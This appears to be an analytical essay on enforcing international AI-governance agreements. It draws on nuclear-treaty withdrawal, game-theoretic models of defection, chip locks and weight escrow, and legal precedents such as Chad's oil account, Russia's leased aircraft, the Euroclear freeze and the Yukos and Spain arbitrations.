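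Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he suspected the IAEA's request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. An inspection system for AI chips could raise the same suspicion, because a list of every large data center could also be used to choose targets. After an attack, a state might close its data centers to inspectors out of fear, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was afraid or cheating.

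In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 November that Iran was a member of the NPT and upheld its commitments (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). But on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP*, 2026). By 23 November parliament had withdrawal bills ready, and a senior lawmaker said it would act as soon as the state decided to leave (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

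Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that Iran should stay in the treaty. In an article that Tabnak (2026) presents in Persian, he warns that leaving and deciding to build a bomb might make Iran more vulnerable to attack before it had a credible deterrent. A state that wanted to break an AI escrow might reason similarly. It could stay in the treaty and obstruct the inspectors, which would leave its intentions in doubt and avoid the reaction to an open withdrawal.

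### When leaving pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would gain by abandoning an AI agreement. Two rival powers have agreed to avoid dangerous AI development, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one defects, the other finds out and follows, and they race. With probability q, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side achieves dominance, worth U, and the loser gets 0. Let p be the chance that the state that defected first wins a race that avoids catastrophe. Defecting first is then worth, on average,

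U × (1 − q) × p,

and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, dominance is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Defecting is worthwhile only if p is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They think inspections could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to make such good odds very unlikely. They consider 10% reasonable partly because the median machine learning researcher in a 2023 survey saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The risk would presumably be higher without any international coordination.

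Even with no risk of catastrophe, the threshold for p would be 1 / 1.5, or 67%, so the 10% risk raises it only a little. If the first defector has a 70% chance of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, slightly more than keeping the agreement. A 10% risk reduces this to 0.945, so the agreement holds. A perceived risk of 10% can therefore sustain an agreement only if it was already close to stable.

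The result also depends heavily on how much states want to dominate. If dominance is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold at the same risk falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this and calculate that a risk of about one third would offset the higher value. They also write that the agreement is stable whatever the first defector's odds if the risk q is above 1/U, but their formula gives 1 − 1/U. The correction matters most when U is large. If U is 4, the risk has to exceed 75%, not 25%.

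Another weak assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 in the example with 70% odds, defecting would be worth

0.9 × (1.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.03,

and would pay again.

The two sides in the model are equally strong, but the leader in the running example is well ahead. A leader with a 90% chance of winning a race would stay in the agreement only if it saw a risk of catastrophe above 26%. Its chances would probably improve as its lead grew, so an agreement that held in year one could fail in year four. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. A release escrow makes this harder, because it requires the leader to give away part of its lead in year five.

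### Why inspections may be more stable than locks

Aarne and Petrie think inspections are probably more stable than a lock, even though a lock prevents cheating and inspections only reveal it. In an agreement based on verification, both sides have chips that can run anything. If one side catches the other cheating, it can immediately use its own chips for the forbidden work. Defecting first therefore brings little advantage, and p stays close to one half.

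Under hard locks, a state that has secretly found a bypass can build a lead while its rival's chips are still locked. Suppose p is 55% with inspections and 80% with locks, two figures I made up for illustration. With the values from the main example, cheating is then worth 0.74 under inspections and 1.08 under locks, so hard locks could tempt a state to cheat where inspections would not.

The comparison slightly understates the value of locks because it assumes the lock has already failed. If nobody could bypass the lock, nobody could cheat. Much therefore depends on how likely a state is to find a secret bypass, and on whether searching for one carries any risk. Inspections also leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast and dangerous race. In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes states less willing to defect, but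 it also makes the outcome of defection worse.

The North Korean case is a reason to doubt that detection leads to a quick response. The United States knew about the broken seals almost at once, but it already had nuclear weapons, so it could not respond by starting the same forbidden work. Its options were sanctions, concessions or war. Two AI powers of similar strength could respond more easily, since both could resume training. That response might not work for the group in the running example, because a leader far ahead would have little to fear from the group's chips.

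Aarne and Petrie's conclusion reverses if briefly breaking the rules could bring a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. Near-real-time inspections might leave the cheater only hours. In April 2025, they did not think either outcome was plausible in so short a time.

Copying the weights of a model in escrow, though, may take only a few minutes. The argument for inspections is therefore much stronger for limits on computing power than for escrowed weights.

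### Leaving without the chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it. A party could leave for the same reasons as under the NPT, but would have to give 12 months' notice.

During those months it would have to give up every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could move them abroad to a place that the treaty's Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state would still be subject to "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, if there were credible evidence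 that it was trying to build superintelligence.

North Korea could announce its withdrawal and keep its reactor and fuel rods. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give up its AI chips before its withdrawal takes effect. It could not escape that duty by leaving, and if it left lawfully, it would have almost nothing to use in an AI race. But a state that ignored the duty would still have the chips on its own soil, as North Korea had the rods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to exit are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea's willingness to put up with sanctions.

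They therefore suggest harder measures outside the withdrawal terms. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centers that would shut them down permanently. They also mention multi-country licences and data centers held abroad as collateral. The draft itself would let the Executive Council limit chip production so that no party could build up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

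The draft also covers a state that stays in the treaty but obstructs verification. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the state must turn them off. Inspectors or some other approved mechanism must then check that the chips stay off, which does not help much if the state has closed its data centers to inspectors. The draft permits remote deactivation, which would solve this problem if the parties had installed it beforehand.

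The Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and surprise inspections of suspicious sites need its consensus. The withdrawal article does not suspend a departing member's vote. Unless another rule does, the United States could give notice and then block inspections of its own data centers for a year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly identical exit terms, but its council has 15 members and approves such inspections by majority, so one departing state could not block them alone.

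The threat of force has a doubtful legal basis. The MIRI draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Many governments reject strikes against a threat that is still developing. A state that had withdrawn from the treaty would probably also argue that it no longer consented to such strikes.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes damaged the facilities, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Bombing a data center could similarly destroy the chips while a copy of the weights survived elsewhere. If the withdrawing state had a large technological lead, the group might not dare to use force at all, and would have to rely on the chips and key shares that were already out of that state's reach when it gave notice.

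## Escrow accounts and pledged property: Chad, Russia's aircraft and Euroclear

Lenders and owners tried to put assets beyond a state's reach long before anyone proposed locking AI chips. Chad had to let foreign oil companies pay much of its oil revenue into an account in London. Russian airlines flew aircraft that foreign owners had a right to take back under an international convention. Both arrangements gave the creditor a way to act without the debtor's consent. The Russian central bank's reserves in Belgium were an ordinary, unpledged deposit, but they show what can happen when a custodian's government acts against the depositor. In all three disputes, much depended on which country the asset was in.

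### Chad's oil account in London

Chad was one of the world's poorest countries in the 1990s. It had oil but no coast, so it could export the oil only through a pipeline across Cameroon. The oil companies, led by ExxonMobil, would build the pipeline only with an international development agency as a partner. The World Bank agreed to take part in 2000, although its own evaluators put its share of the eventual $6.5 billion cost at only about 5%. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) gives the fullest account of the project.

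In return, Chad accepted rules on how it could spend the money. Under a 1999 law, the companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into the London account, and that money would first repay the development loans. According to the IMF staff report *Chad* (2007), $10 of every $100 in remaining royalties went into a savings fund for future generations, $72 to priorities such as health, education and roads, and $4.50 to the oil region. The government could spend the other $13.50 as it liked.

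The oil started flowing in 2003, earlier than expected, and prices then rose sharply. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. Meanwhile, Chad was fighting rebels and sheltering refugees from Darfur. Its officials complained to the IMF that the savings fund was growing while the government had to borrow to pay its bills.

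On 29 December 2005 Chad changed the law without the Bank's agreement. It abolished the savings fund, took the $36 million in it and added security to the list of priorities. It also raised the share it could spend freely from 13.5% to 30%. About a week later, the Bank suspended $124 million in loans and froze $125 million in the London account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, said the Bank would have to change its own decisions if Chad wanted to use its sovereign right to change the law.

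So far the account had worked much as a foreign escrow should. Chad's parliament could change Chadian law, but it could not order a bank in London to release the money.

The government managed without the frozen money for several months. The IMF reports that the government at first covered the shortfall with money from the savings fund, sales of exploration licences and the oil companies' first income tax payments. The law had never set aside income tax for priority spending, because nobody expected the companies to owe much before 2010. Chad also temporarily stopped paying its foreign debts.

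Chad then demanded that the oil companies, the source of the money, pay the government directly, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chad and World Bank*. Reuters' *US envoy Donald Yamamoto arrives in Chad amid doubts over oil deal* (2006) reports that in April 2006 Chad threatened to stop oil production at the end of the month unless the Bank unfroze the account or the companies paid at least $100 million. IMF figures for 2005 show that Chad produced about 63 million barrels that year, worth roughly $33 each after transport costs, which suggests that a shutdown would have held up more than $5 million in sales a day. Chad would have lost income too, but much of the cost would have fallen on companies that had not broken any promise.

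The Bank reached an interim deal three days before the deadline, according to Inter Press Service. It agreed to release more than $100 million in three stages, the Sudan Tribune reported, and accepted the end of the savings fund. Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priorities, this time without counting security. A memorandum in July confirmed the 70% target.

The escrow account looks weaker than the freeze alone would suggest, because the evaluators also report that the companies stopped paying into it for a time at Chad's request, with a waiver from the Bank and the other public lender. There were unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalize the project. One person the evaluators interviewed said the lockbox had turned out to be "made of tissue paper".

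Chad missed the new target as well, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In 2007 it spent about 58% of its budget on the priorities. In August 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early, and on 5 September Chad paid the remaining $65.7 million, roughly 3% of the government's revenue that year. In a statement reprinted in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the Bank said it could not continue to support the project under these circumstances.

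The freeze was a weak penalty for a government fighting for survival. International Crisis Group argues that it prompted Chad to threaten the oil companies instead of backing down, and that the money Chad moved to the army helped it defeat the rebellion in 2009. The Bank's evaluators say that oil revenue had become much larger than foreign aid, which reduced the Bank's influence. In the terms of Patell and Guest's model, Chad's gain from breaking the promise had grown more than the amount it stood to lose.

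The freeze kept the money in London, safe from the army, but it also did nothing for the people who were supposed to benefit, since the frozen money did not pay for any schools in Chad. Still, the evaluators think Chad probably spent more on the priorities than it would have without the Bank.

For an AI escrow, the most important difference is between a single deposit and a series of them. The money already in London was fairly secure, but Chad controlled the oil that produced the next payment. If the leader in the running example promised to deposit a new model every year, a perfect lock on the first model would not make it deposit later ones. The income tax payments also suggest that an agreement covering only particular models or chips may miss whatever later becomes most valuable.

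### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol protect companies that lease out aircraft. The legal essay *Unlawful Seizure* explains that a lessor can record its claim in an international registry and recover the aircraft if the airline defaults. The protocol also provides for a form that the airline signs in advance and cannot withdraw without the lessor's consent. With this form, the lessor can ask the authorities to remove the aircraft from the national register and let it leave the country.

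Russia had joined the convention, but according to Insurance Journal (2022), the lessors doubted that Russian courts would uphold their rights, so they usually had the aircraft registered in Bermuda or Ireland. Their leases also typically sent disputes to English courts.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions forced lessors to cancel their Russian leases. Bermuda and Ireland suspended the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness, so the planes could no longer legally fly. According to Flightradar24, Russia passed a law on 14 March that let airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register. Russell's *Russia Re-Registers Foreign Aircraft as Lessors Cut their losses on aircraft* reports that the aviation data company IBA counted more than 150 re-registrations from 13 to 18 March.

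Russian airlines were leasing 515 aircraft from foreign lessors on the day of the invasion. By late March the lessors had recovered 79, or about 15%, and about 428 were still in Russia or Belarus, according to Airline Weekly's *Private Russian Airlines Open to Returning Leased Aircraft* (2022). Gordon estimated in *Russia sets plan to steal $10 billion worth of foreign planes* (2022) that the whole fleet was worth around $10 billion.

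The lessors had the same kinds of rights over all these planes, but could enforce those rights only where local authorities cooperated. Fortune (2022) reported that lessors took back aircraft that landed at foreign airports, until Russian airlines stopped almost all international flights to protect the rest. Simon Wong, a lawyer quoted in AIN's *Lessors in Asymmetric Fight to Repossess Russian Aircraft* (2022), said that courts outside Russia could quickly detain a plane, but inside Russia the lessor might need the airline's cooperation. A lessor that won in an English court would still have had to enforce the judgment in Russia.

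Russia's actions probably also breached the Chicago Convention, which governs aircraft registration, according to White & Case's *Aviation Insurance and Other Claims Arising out of Russian Sanctions*. The council of the UN's aviation agency called on Russia to stop but could not move the planes.

Bermuda's suspended certificates resemble an operating licence for a chip, because in both cases an authority abroad can withdraw permission to use a machine. But an aircraft can take off without a valid certificate, and Russia could issue a new one. A chip that accepts only licences signed with a particular key will not run on a replacement licence from the host government. The aircraft case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a legal licence alone, but little evidence about whether a state could break a hardware lock.

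Withdrawing permission did have some effect, because a Russian airline risked losing a disputed plane if it flew it to a country that respected the lessor's claim. The owner of locked AI chips would not face this risk, because it never needs to send them abroad. If the group in the running example broke the lock, it could use the chips at home for as long as they worked.

The lessors recovered some of their money more easily than their planes. The Irish lessor Avolon initially stood to lose just under $400 million, but its exposure fell below $200 million after it recovered four jets and drew on security and letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the holder presents the agreed documents. If the bank is outside the debtor's country, the debtor's government cannot easily stop the payment. This arrangement resembles a collateral escrow, and it worked, although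 it was too small to cover the whole loss.

Other companies lost far more. Air Lease wrote off $802 million for 27 jets, and AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, claimed $3.5 billion from its insurers for about 100 aircraft. Many insurers refused to pay. The Irish Times (2024) reported that some tried to have the cases heard in Russia, under whose laws the original contracts were signed.

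In September 2023 AerCap said it had received $645 million from a Russian insurer to settle its claims over 17 aircraft leased to the Aeroflot group. The Russian government had set aside public money for such deals. The deals let the airlines keep the planes without a dispute over who owned them. In June 2025 the High Court in London found that AerCap and several other lessors could recover more than $4.5 billion under their war-risk policies, including about $1 billion for AerCap. The judge found that the lessors had lost the planes on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export.

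These payments made up for much of the financial loss, but most of the aircraft remained in Russia. The London judgment hardly penalized Russia, because insurers had to pay rather than the government that kept the planes. Insurance could work similarly for the extra chips in the example if the group could buy replacements with the money. It would be much less useful for a stolen model, because paying the leader would not make the weights secret again.

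### Russia's reserves in Belgium

Euroclear holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades between them. The Russian central bank had kept a large part of its foreign reserves there. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU froze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets, of which Euroclear held around €193 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Moscow court orders Euroclear to pay compensation to Russia’s central bank* (2026).

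The EU forbade Euroclear to carry out the Russian central bank's instructions, and Euroclear obeyed, so nobody had to seize a building or break a lock. As Russian-owned bonds matured, cash built up in Euroclear's accounts and earned interest. Since 2024 the EU has taken most of Euroclear's profits on that cash to help Ukraine, but it has not taken the reserves themselves.

Russia had spread its reserves over several countries, normally a sensible precaution, but the United States, Britain, Japan and other allies of Ukraine imposed their own freezes at about the same time as the EU. Together they blocked roughly $300 billion.

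Until December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russia's money expired every six months unless all 27 member states agreed to renew it, so a single government could have ended it by refusing. On 12 December the EU adopted an open-ended ban on returning the money, which it could pass without unanimity. The renewals had posed the same problem as flexHEG's expiring firmware, and the EU solved it by making the money stay frozen by default.

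A week later, EU leaders set aside a plan to use the frozen money for a loan to Ukraine. Belgium was not convinced that the other members would protect it from Russian retaliation. The EU decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the capital markets and lend it to Ukraine without interest. It kept open the option of using the Russian assets to repay that loan.

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow the same month. In May 2026, after closed hearings, the court awarded the bank the full 18.2 trillion rubles (about $250 billion) it had sought. Euroclear's lawyers said the trial had been unfair. The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Orders Euroclear to Pay Around $250Bln Over Frozen Assets* (2026) reports that Euroclear did not recognize the court's jurisdiction, and that legal analysts saw no clear way for Russia to get its case into a European court. The Brussels Times' *Moscow court moves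 to recover €217 billion from Euroclear* reports that the Moscow court allowed the central bank to seek payment at once in Russia or an allied country.

Both sides then took further legal action. In June, Belgian media reported that Euroclear was suing the central bank in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). In July, Euroclear lost its appeal in Russia and still refused to pay (Colliander, *Euroclear förlorar i rysk domstol*, 2026). In September, the central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering its money, according to Russian state media (Sputnik, *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026).

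In practice, each government has power over the assets on its own territory, so Russia can most easily collect what is already in Russia. Reports in late 2025 put the customer assets that Euroclear held there at roughly €16 billion to €17 billion, less than a tenth of the Russian reserves that Euroclear held in Europe.

### Is the freeze lawful?

Russia calls the freeze theft. Its central bank argues that using the assets to help Ukraine violates sovereign immunity, which protects states and their property from other states' authority. This protection is usually especially strong for central bank reserves, because governments need them to pay for imports and support their currencies. If one government can block another's reserves over a political dispute, no state can be sure its deposits abroad are safe.

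Supporters of the freeze reply that immunity mainly limits what courts can do, such as seizing state property to satisfy a judgment, and that no court ordered this freeze. They also defend the freeze as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows a state to take in response to a serious breach if the act is proportionate and aims to make the other state comply. Russia's invasion breached a rule that protects every country, and the EU could in principle return the money if Russia ended the war and paid for the damage.

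One difficulty is that Russia did not attack the EU, and lawyers disagree about whether states that are not the victims may take countermeasures. The UN's International Law Commission deliberately left the question open in 2001. An open-ended freeze also looks less temporary each year. Even so, the argument for freezing the reserves seems much stronger than the argument for confiscating them, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible.

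The EU froze Russia's central bank assets within days of the invasion, but almost four years later it still would not use them for a loan to Ukraine. A third country may therefore be quick to withhold an asset but very slow to hand it to the injured party. Withholding is enough to prevent delivery in a release escrow, but a collateral escrow needs a custodian willing to carry out the penalty. Belgium's fear of retaliation suggests that a host may hesitate to do so even when it fully controls the asset.

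Delay would also harm an escrowed model more than frozen reserves, because the model becomes outdated. Russia could still spend its reserves if the EU released them after several years, though it would have lost most of the interest.

### Where to put the keys, the weights and the chips

In the running example, the designers have to choose between the leader's territory, the group's territory and third countries, none of which is best for everything.

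| Asset | With the leader | With the group | In a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key shares | The leader can withhold them | The group can open the file early if it has enough of them | The host can freeze them, perhaps together with its allies |
| Encrypted weights | The leader can delete the copy | Nobody else can take the copy away, but it is useless without the key | The host can keep both sides from reaching the copy |
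| Locked chips | The leader can refuse to send them | The group keeps them, and the lock decides whether they run | The host can keep them, and use them if it defeats the lock |

The Russian aircraft are a good argument for shipping promised chips to the group in advance. If the leader changed its mind in year four, it would be in the same position as the aircraft lessors, with a legal claim to machines it could not recover. For the same reason, anything protected only by a contract would be unsafe in the group's territory. Russia took only a few weeks to override the lessors' legal protections, so the leader should send the chips early only if it trusts the hardware lock.

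Chips that the leader pledges as collateral should also be outside its territory, but if the group holds them, it could falsely claim that the leader had broken its promise and keep them. A third country has less reason to invent a breach, although Belgium's caution suggests that such a country might be too timid to act on a real one. The agreement could reduce this problem by promising from the start to compensate the host country for any retaliation. Belgium had to negotiate such protection while Russia was already threatening it.

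The encrypted weights are easier to place because the leader can store copies in all three locations. A freeze in a third country would not affect a copy held by the group, but the leader can never take that copy back.

That leaves the key shares, some of which have to be in third countries. But the freeze of Russia's reserves shows that spreading shares across several countries may not protect them, because an EU regulation binds custodians in all 27 member states. If the leader put three of five shares in Belgium, France and Germany, and any three could restore the key, a single EU decision could block delivery. The designers should treat states that are likely to impose sanctions together as one bloc, and give each bloc at most two of the five shares. They would also need hosts that are on bad terms with one another, and such states will be harder to recruit into the same treaty.

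An agreement could exempt the shares from future sanctions, much as Kazakhstan exempted the IAEA's uranium from new legislation. The Russian central bank had no comparable promise from Belgium or the EU. But if the group invaded a neighbor in year three, the hosts would be under great pressure to break such a promise, and many people would think they should. The parties would do better to decide beforehand which events justify a delay and who judges whether they have happened.

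The leader could use Chad's tactic with anything it still controls, for example by threatening to stop firmware updates or cancel later shipments unless the custodians changed the terms. To prevent this, everything the group needs for delivery in year five should be outside the leader's control from the first day. The agreement should also specify who may accept a buyout. In Chad, the Bank and the government ended the arrangement between themselves, and the intended beneficiaries of the oil money had no veto. The group should have a veto, so that the leader cannot persuade the custodians to accept a payment and close the escrow.

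## Investment arbitration against states that refuse to pay

Chad's lenders and the aircraft lessors did best where they already held something valuable outside the debtor's country. Most foreign investors have no such security. A company that builds a mine or a power plant abroad depends on the host government's promises, and if the government breaks them, the company would normally sue in that government's own courts. Under investment treaties, states agree in advance that a foreign investor may instead bring a claim against them before a panel of independent arbitrators, whose decision, called an award, is binding.

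Investment arbitration is probably the closest thing in law to a self-executing commitment. A state that changes its mind can't stop the case, and courts in most of the world have to recognize the award, but the winning investor still has to collect the money.

### A case the state cannot stop

The main treaty is the *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1965), which created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution in Washington. A state that joins must arbitrate only the disputes it has separately consented to arbitrate, usually through an investment treaty that offers arbitration to every investor from the other country. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. Under Article 25, neither side can then withdraw its consent unilaterally. Article 26 rules out other remedies unless the parties agree otherwise, although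 a state may require investors to try its own courts first as a condition of its consent.

The rules also make it harder for a state to obstruct the case. Each side normally picks one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a third. If the tribunal is not complete after 90 days, the World Bank's president fills the empty seats at either side's request. (Kazakhstan's agreement to host the IAEA's uranium allows six months for each vacancy.) If a state's arbitrator resigns without the tribunal's consent, the president picks the replacement. The tribunal decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction. If the state stays away, the investor can ask the tribunal to decide without it, but still has to prove its case, because the state's absence does not count as an admission.

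Article 53 rules out any appeal to a court. The losing side can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award on five narrow grounds, such as corruption or a serious breach of procedure. ICSID reports that committees had annulled 5% of its awards by the end of 2023.

Under Article 54 of the ICSID Convention, every member state must treat the sum awarded as if its own courts had ordered the payment in a final judgment. The investor only has to show a certified copy of the award. ICSID (2024) reviewed 124 court decisions and found that the overwhelming majority recognized and enforced ICSID awards. One exception was a 2021 ruling in the British Virgin Islands that Pakistan was immune from the court's jurisdiction.

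Awards made outside this system usually rely on the 1958 New York Convention, which has more than 170 member states and gives courts more reasons to refuse enforcement. According to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide to treaty claims by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, these include an invalid arbitration agreement, an improperly formed tribunal and a conflict with the country's public policy. A court may also refuse if the courts at the arbitration's seat, its legal home, have set the award aside. The drafters of the ICSID Convention considered a public-policy exception and voted against it.

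### Immunity from execution

Courts have generally held that a state that joins the ICSID Convention gives up its immunity from having an award recognized. Seizing the state's property to pay the award, which lawyers call execution, is a separate step. Article 55 of the Convention leaves each country's rules on immunity from execution unchanged, and those rules protect most state property.

Whether a creditor can seize a state's property usually depends on what the property is for. A creditor may be able to seize a building that a state rents out for profit, but not its embassy. Without this rule, an unpaid mining company could empty the account that pays a country's diplomats. But the rule also lets a state that doesn't want to pay dispute what its property is for. Under British law, according to the law firm Aceris Law, a statement from a diplomatic official is sufficient evidence that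 property does not serve commercial purposes. The money of a foreign central bank is protected whatever its purpose.

A state can waive this immunity, but without a waiver an investor may win a judgment against a rich country and still find nothing to seize. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who won an award against Russia, spent more than a decade looking for assets in several countries. Quinn Emanuel says the delays gave Russia time to move or shield its property, and that he recovered only part of the money.

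### Yukos: $50 billion and some vodka brands

Yukos was once Russia's largest private oil producer. *Hulley v Russia* (2026), an English High Court judgment, recounts how the authorities arrested its most prominent owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003 and sent the company tax demands of more than $24 billion. In 2004 they auctioned its main production business for $9.37 billion to a newly created firm, which the state oil company Rosneft quickly bought.

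Three companies that had held about 61% of Yukos brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. Russia took part and argued, among other things, that the owners had acquired Yukos illegally. In July 2014 the tribunal ordered Russia to pay just over $50 billion, after deducting 25% because tax fraud by Yukos had contributed to the losses.

Russia had signed the ICSID Convention but never ratified it, so the shareholders had to use the New York Convention. The seat was The Hague, so Dutch courts could set the awards aside, and Russia kept the matter in those courts for eleven years. A district court set the awards aside in 2016. Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* explains that the court did not consider Russia bound by the Energy Charter Treaty's offer of arbitration because Russia had applied the treaty only provisionally. An appeals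 court disagreed in 2020 and restored the awards.

In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted one of Russia's objections in the Yukos arbitration case and rejected the rest (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). It ruled that the appeals court should have let Russia argue that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. Judges in Amsterdam rejected that argument in 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. AP (2025) quotes the court as calling this a "definitive end" to the legal battle over the award.

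It ended only the Dutch part. The shareholders had also gone to court in London in January 2015, but that case was largely on hold during the Dutch one. On 2 March 2026 the judge, Robert Bright, allowed them to enforce the damages, but not the award of legal costs. He rejected Russia's complaints about the owners' behaviour, saying that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest". Russia is appealing. In October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security because of the risk that it would refuse to pay if it lost, according to *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* (Simson, 2026).

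The American case has been on hold since November, when a judge in Washington paused it while a higher court decides a parallel appeal (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*). The shareholders had opposed the pause (Hanson 2026, *Ex-Yukos Shareholders Say Pause Unwarranted In $50B Case*).

OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) estimates that Russia now owes more than $65 billion, including interest. The shareholders have recovered about $1.9 million, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). That is roughly $3 for every $100,000 owed. The money came largely from an auction of rights to 18 vodka brands, including Stolichnaya, the Russian news site The Insider reports.

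Their attempts to seize property in Belgium and France mostly failed. According to the newspaper Kommersant, courts lifted most of the seizures because the property belonged to organizations that Russia controlled, not to the Russian state itself. The Russian central bank reserves frozen at Euroclear would cover the debt several times over. But in September 2026 an EU court refused to let two of the shareholder companies join the central bank's lawsuit over the freeze, because a claim to Russian assets did not give them a direct interest in the outcome.

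Russia also loses little by waiting. The awards accrue interest at the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which is less than Russia normally pays to borrow. A state that doubts its creditors will ever collect has no financial reason to pay sooner.

### Spain and the conflict with EU law

Spain is a more surprising defaulter, since it is a rich democracy with property all over the world. In 2007 it guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for the working life of their plants. This attracted an estimated €13 billion in foreign investment, according to Quinn Emanuel. After the financial crisis Spain replaced these prices with less generous payments, even for plants that were already running. Investors brought more than fifty claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, worth over $10 billion in total, and won a substantial majority of those decided by 2026. Spain did better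 against investors who had relied only on general legislation rather than a specific promise.

Spain's main excuse for not paying is that EU law forbids it. In the Achmea case of 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against arbitration under a treaty between two member states, because arbitrators outside the EU's court system might decide questions of EU law. In 2021 the court extended this reasoning to Energy Charter Treaty claims by investors from one member state against another. The European Commission also regards compensation for a lost subsidy as a new subsidy that needs its approval. In March 2025 it decided that Spain could not lawfully pay the €101 million award in the Antin case.

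Courts outside the EU have been much less sympathetic. In April 2023 the High Court of Australia held that by joining the ICSID Convention Spain had waived its immunity from court recognition of awards. In August 2024 an appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts could hear cases to enforce such awards, and two months later the English Court of Appeal upheld enforcement of the Antin award.

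Investors who win these cases still have to find property to seize. Quinn Emanuel notes that British courts have been willing to allow enforcement against Spanish property in London. Creditors have also gone after air-traffic fees that Eurocontrol, an agency in Brussels, collects for Spain. The number of unpaid awards still rose from eight to fifteen in one year, and at least $1.3 billion was outstanding. Those figures are a few years old, so the debt is probably larger now.

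Spain could refuse to pay by pointing to a competing legal duty under a system it had helped to create, without leaving the ICSID Convention or ignoring its courts. A custodian of a key share could be in the same position if the escrow treaty required it to release the share and a later law forbade the release. A chip with a release date in its firmware would unlock regardless of which law took priority.

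A court can also act too early, as one of the Spanish cases shows. In February 2020 an Australian court ruled in favor of enforcing an award to Eiser, another investor in Spanish solar power. Four months later an ICSID committee annulled the award. If Spain had already paid, it could have asked for its money back, but a leader whose model the custodians had released by mistake would have no such remedy.

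### Crystallex and the shares in Citgo

Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had a contract to develop a large gold deposit in Venezuela until the government canceled it in 2011. In 2016 a tribunal awarded the company about $1.2 billion plus interest. Venezuela paid part of the debt under a settlement but soon stopped.

Crystallex went after Citgo, an American refiner and a much better target than vodka trademarks. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owns Citgo through a chain of holding companies. PDVSA is legally separate from the state, and this kind of separation had frustrated the Yukos shareholders in Belgium and France. But in August 2018 Leonard Stark, a federal judge in Delaware, found that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so closely that the company was its "alter ego". He let Crystallex attach PDVSA's shares in Citgo's parent company, and an appeals court upheld his decision the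 following year.

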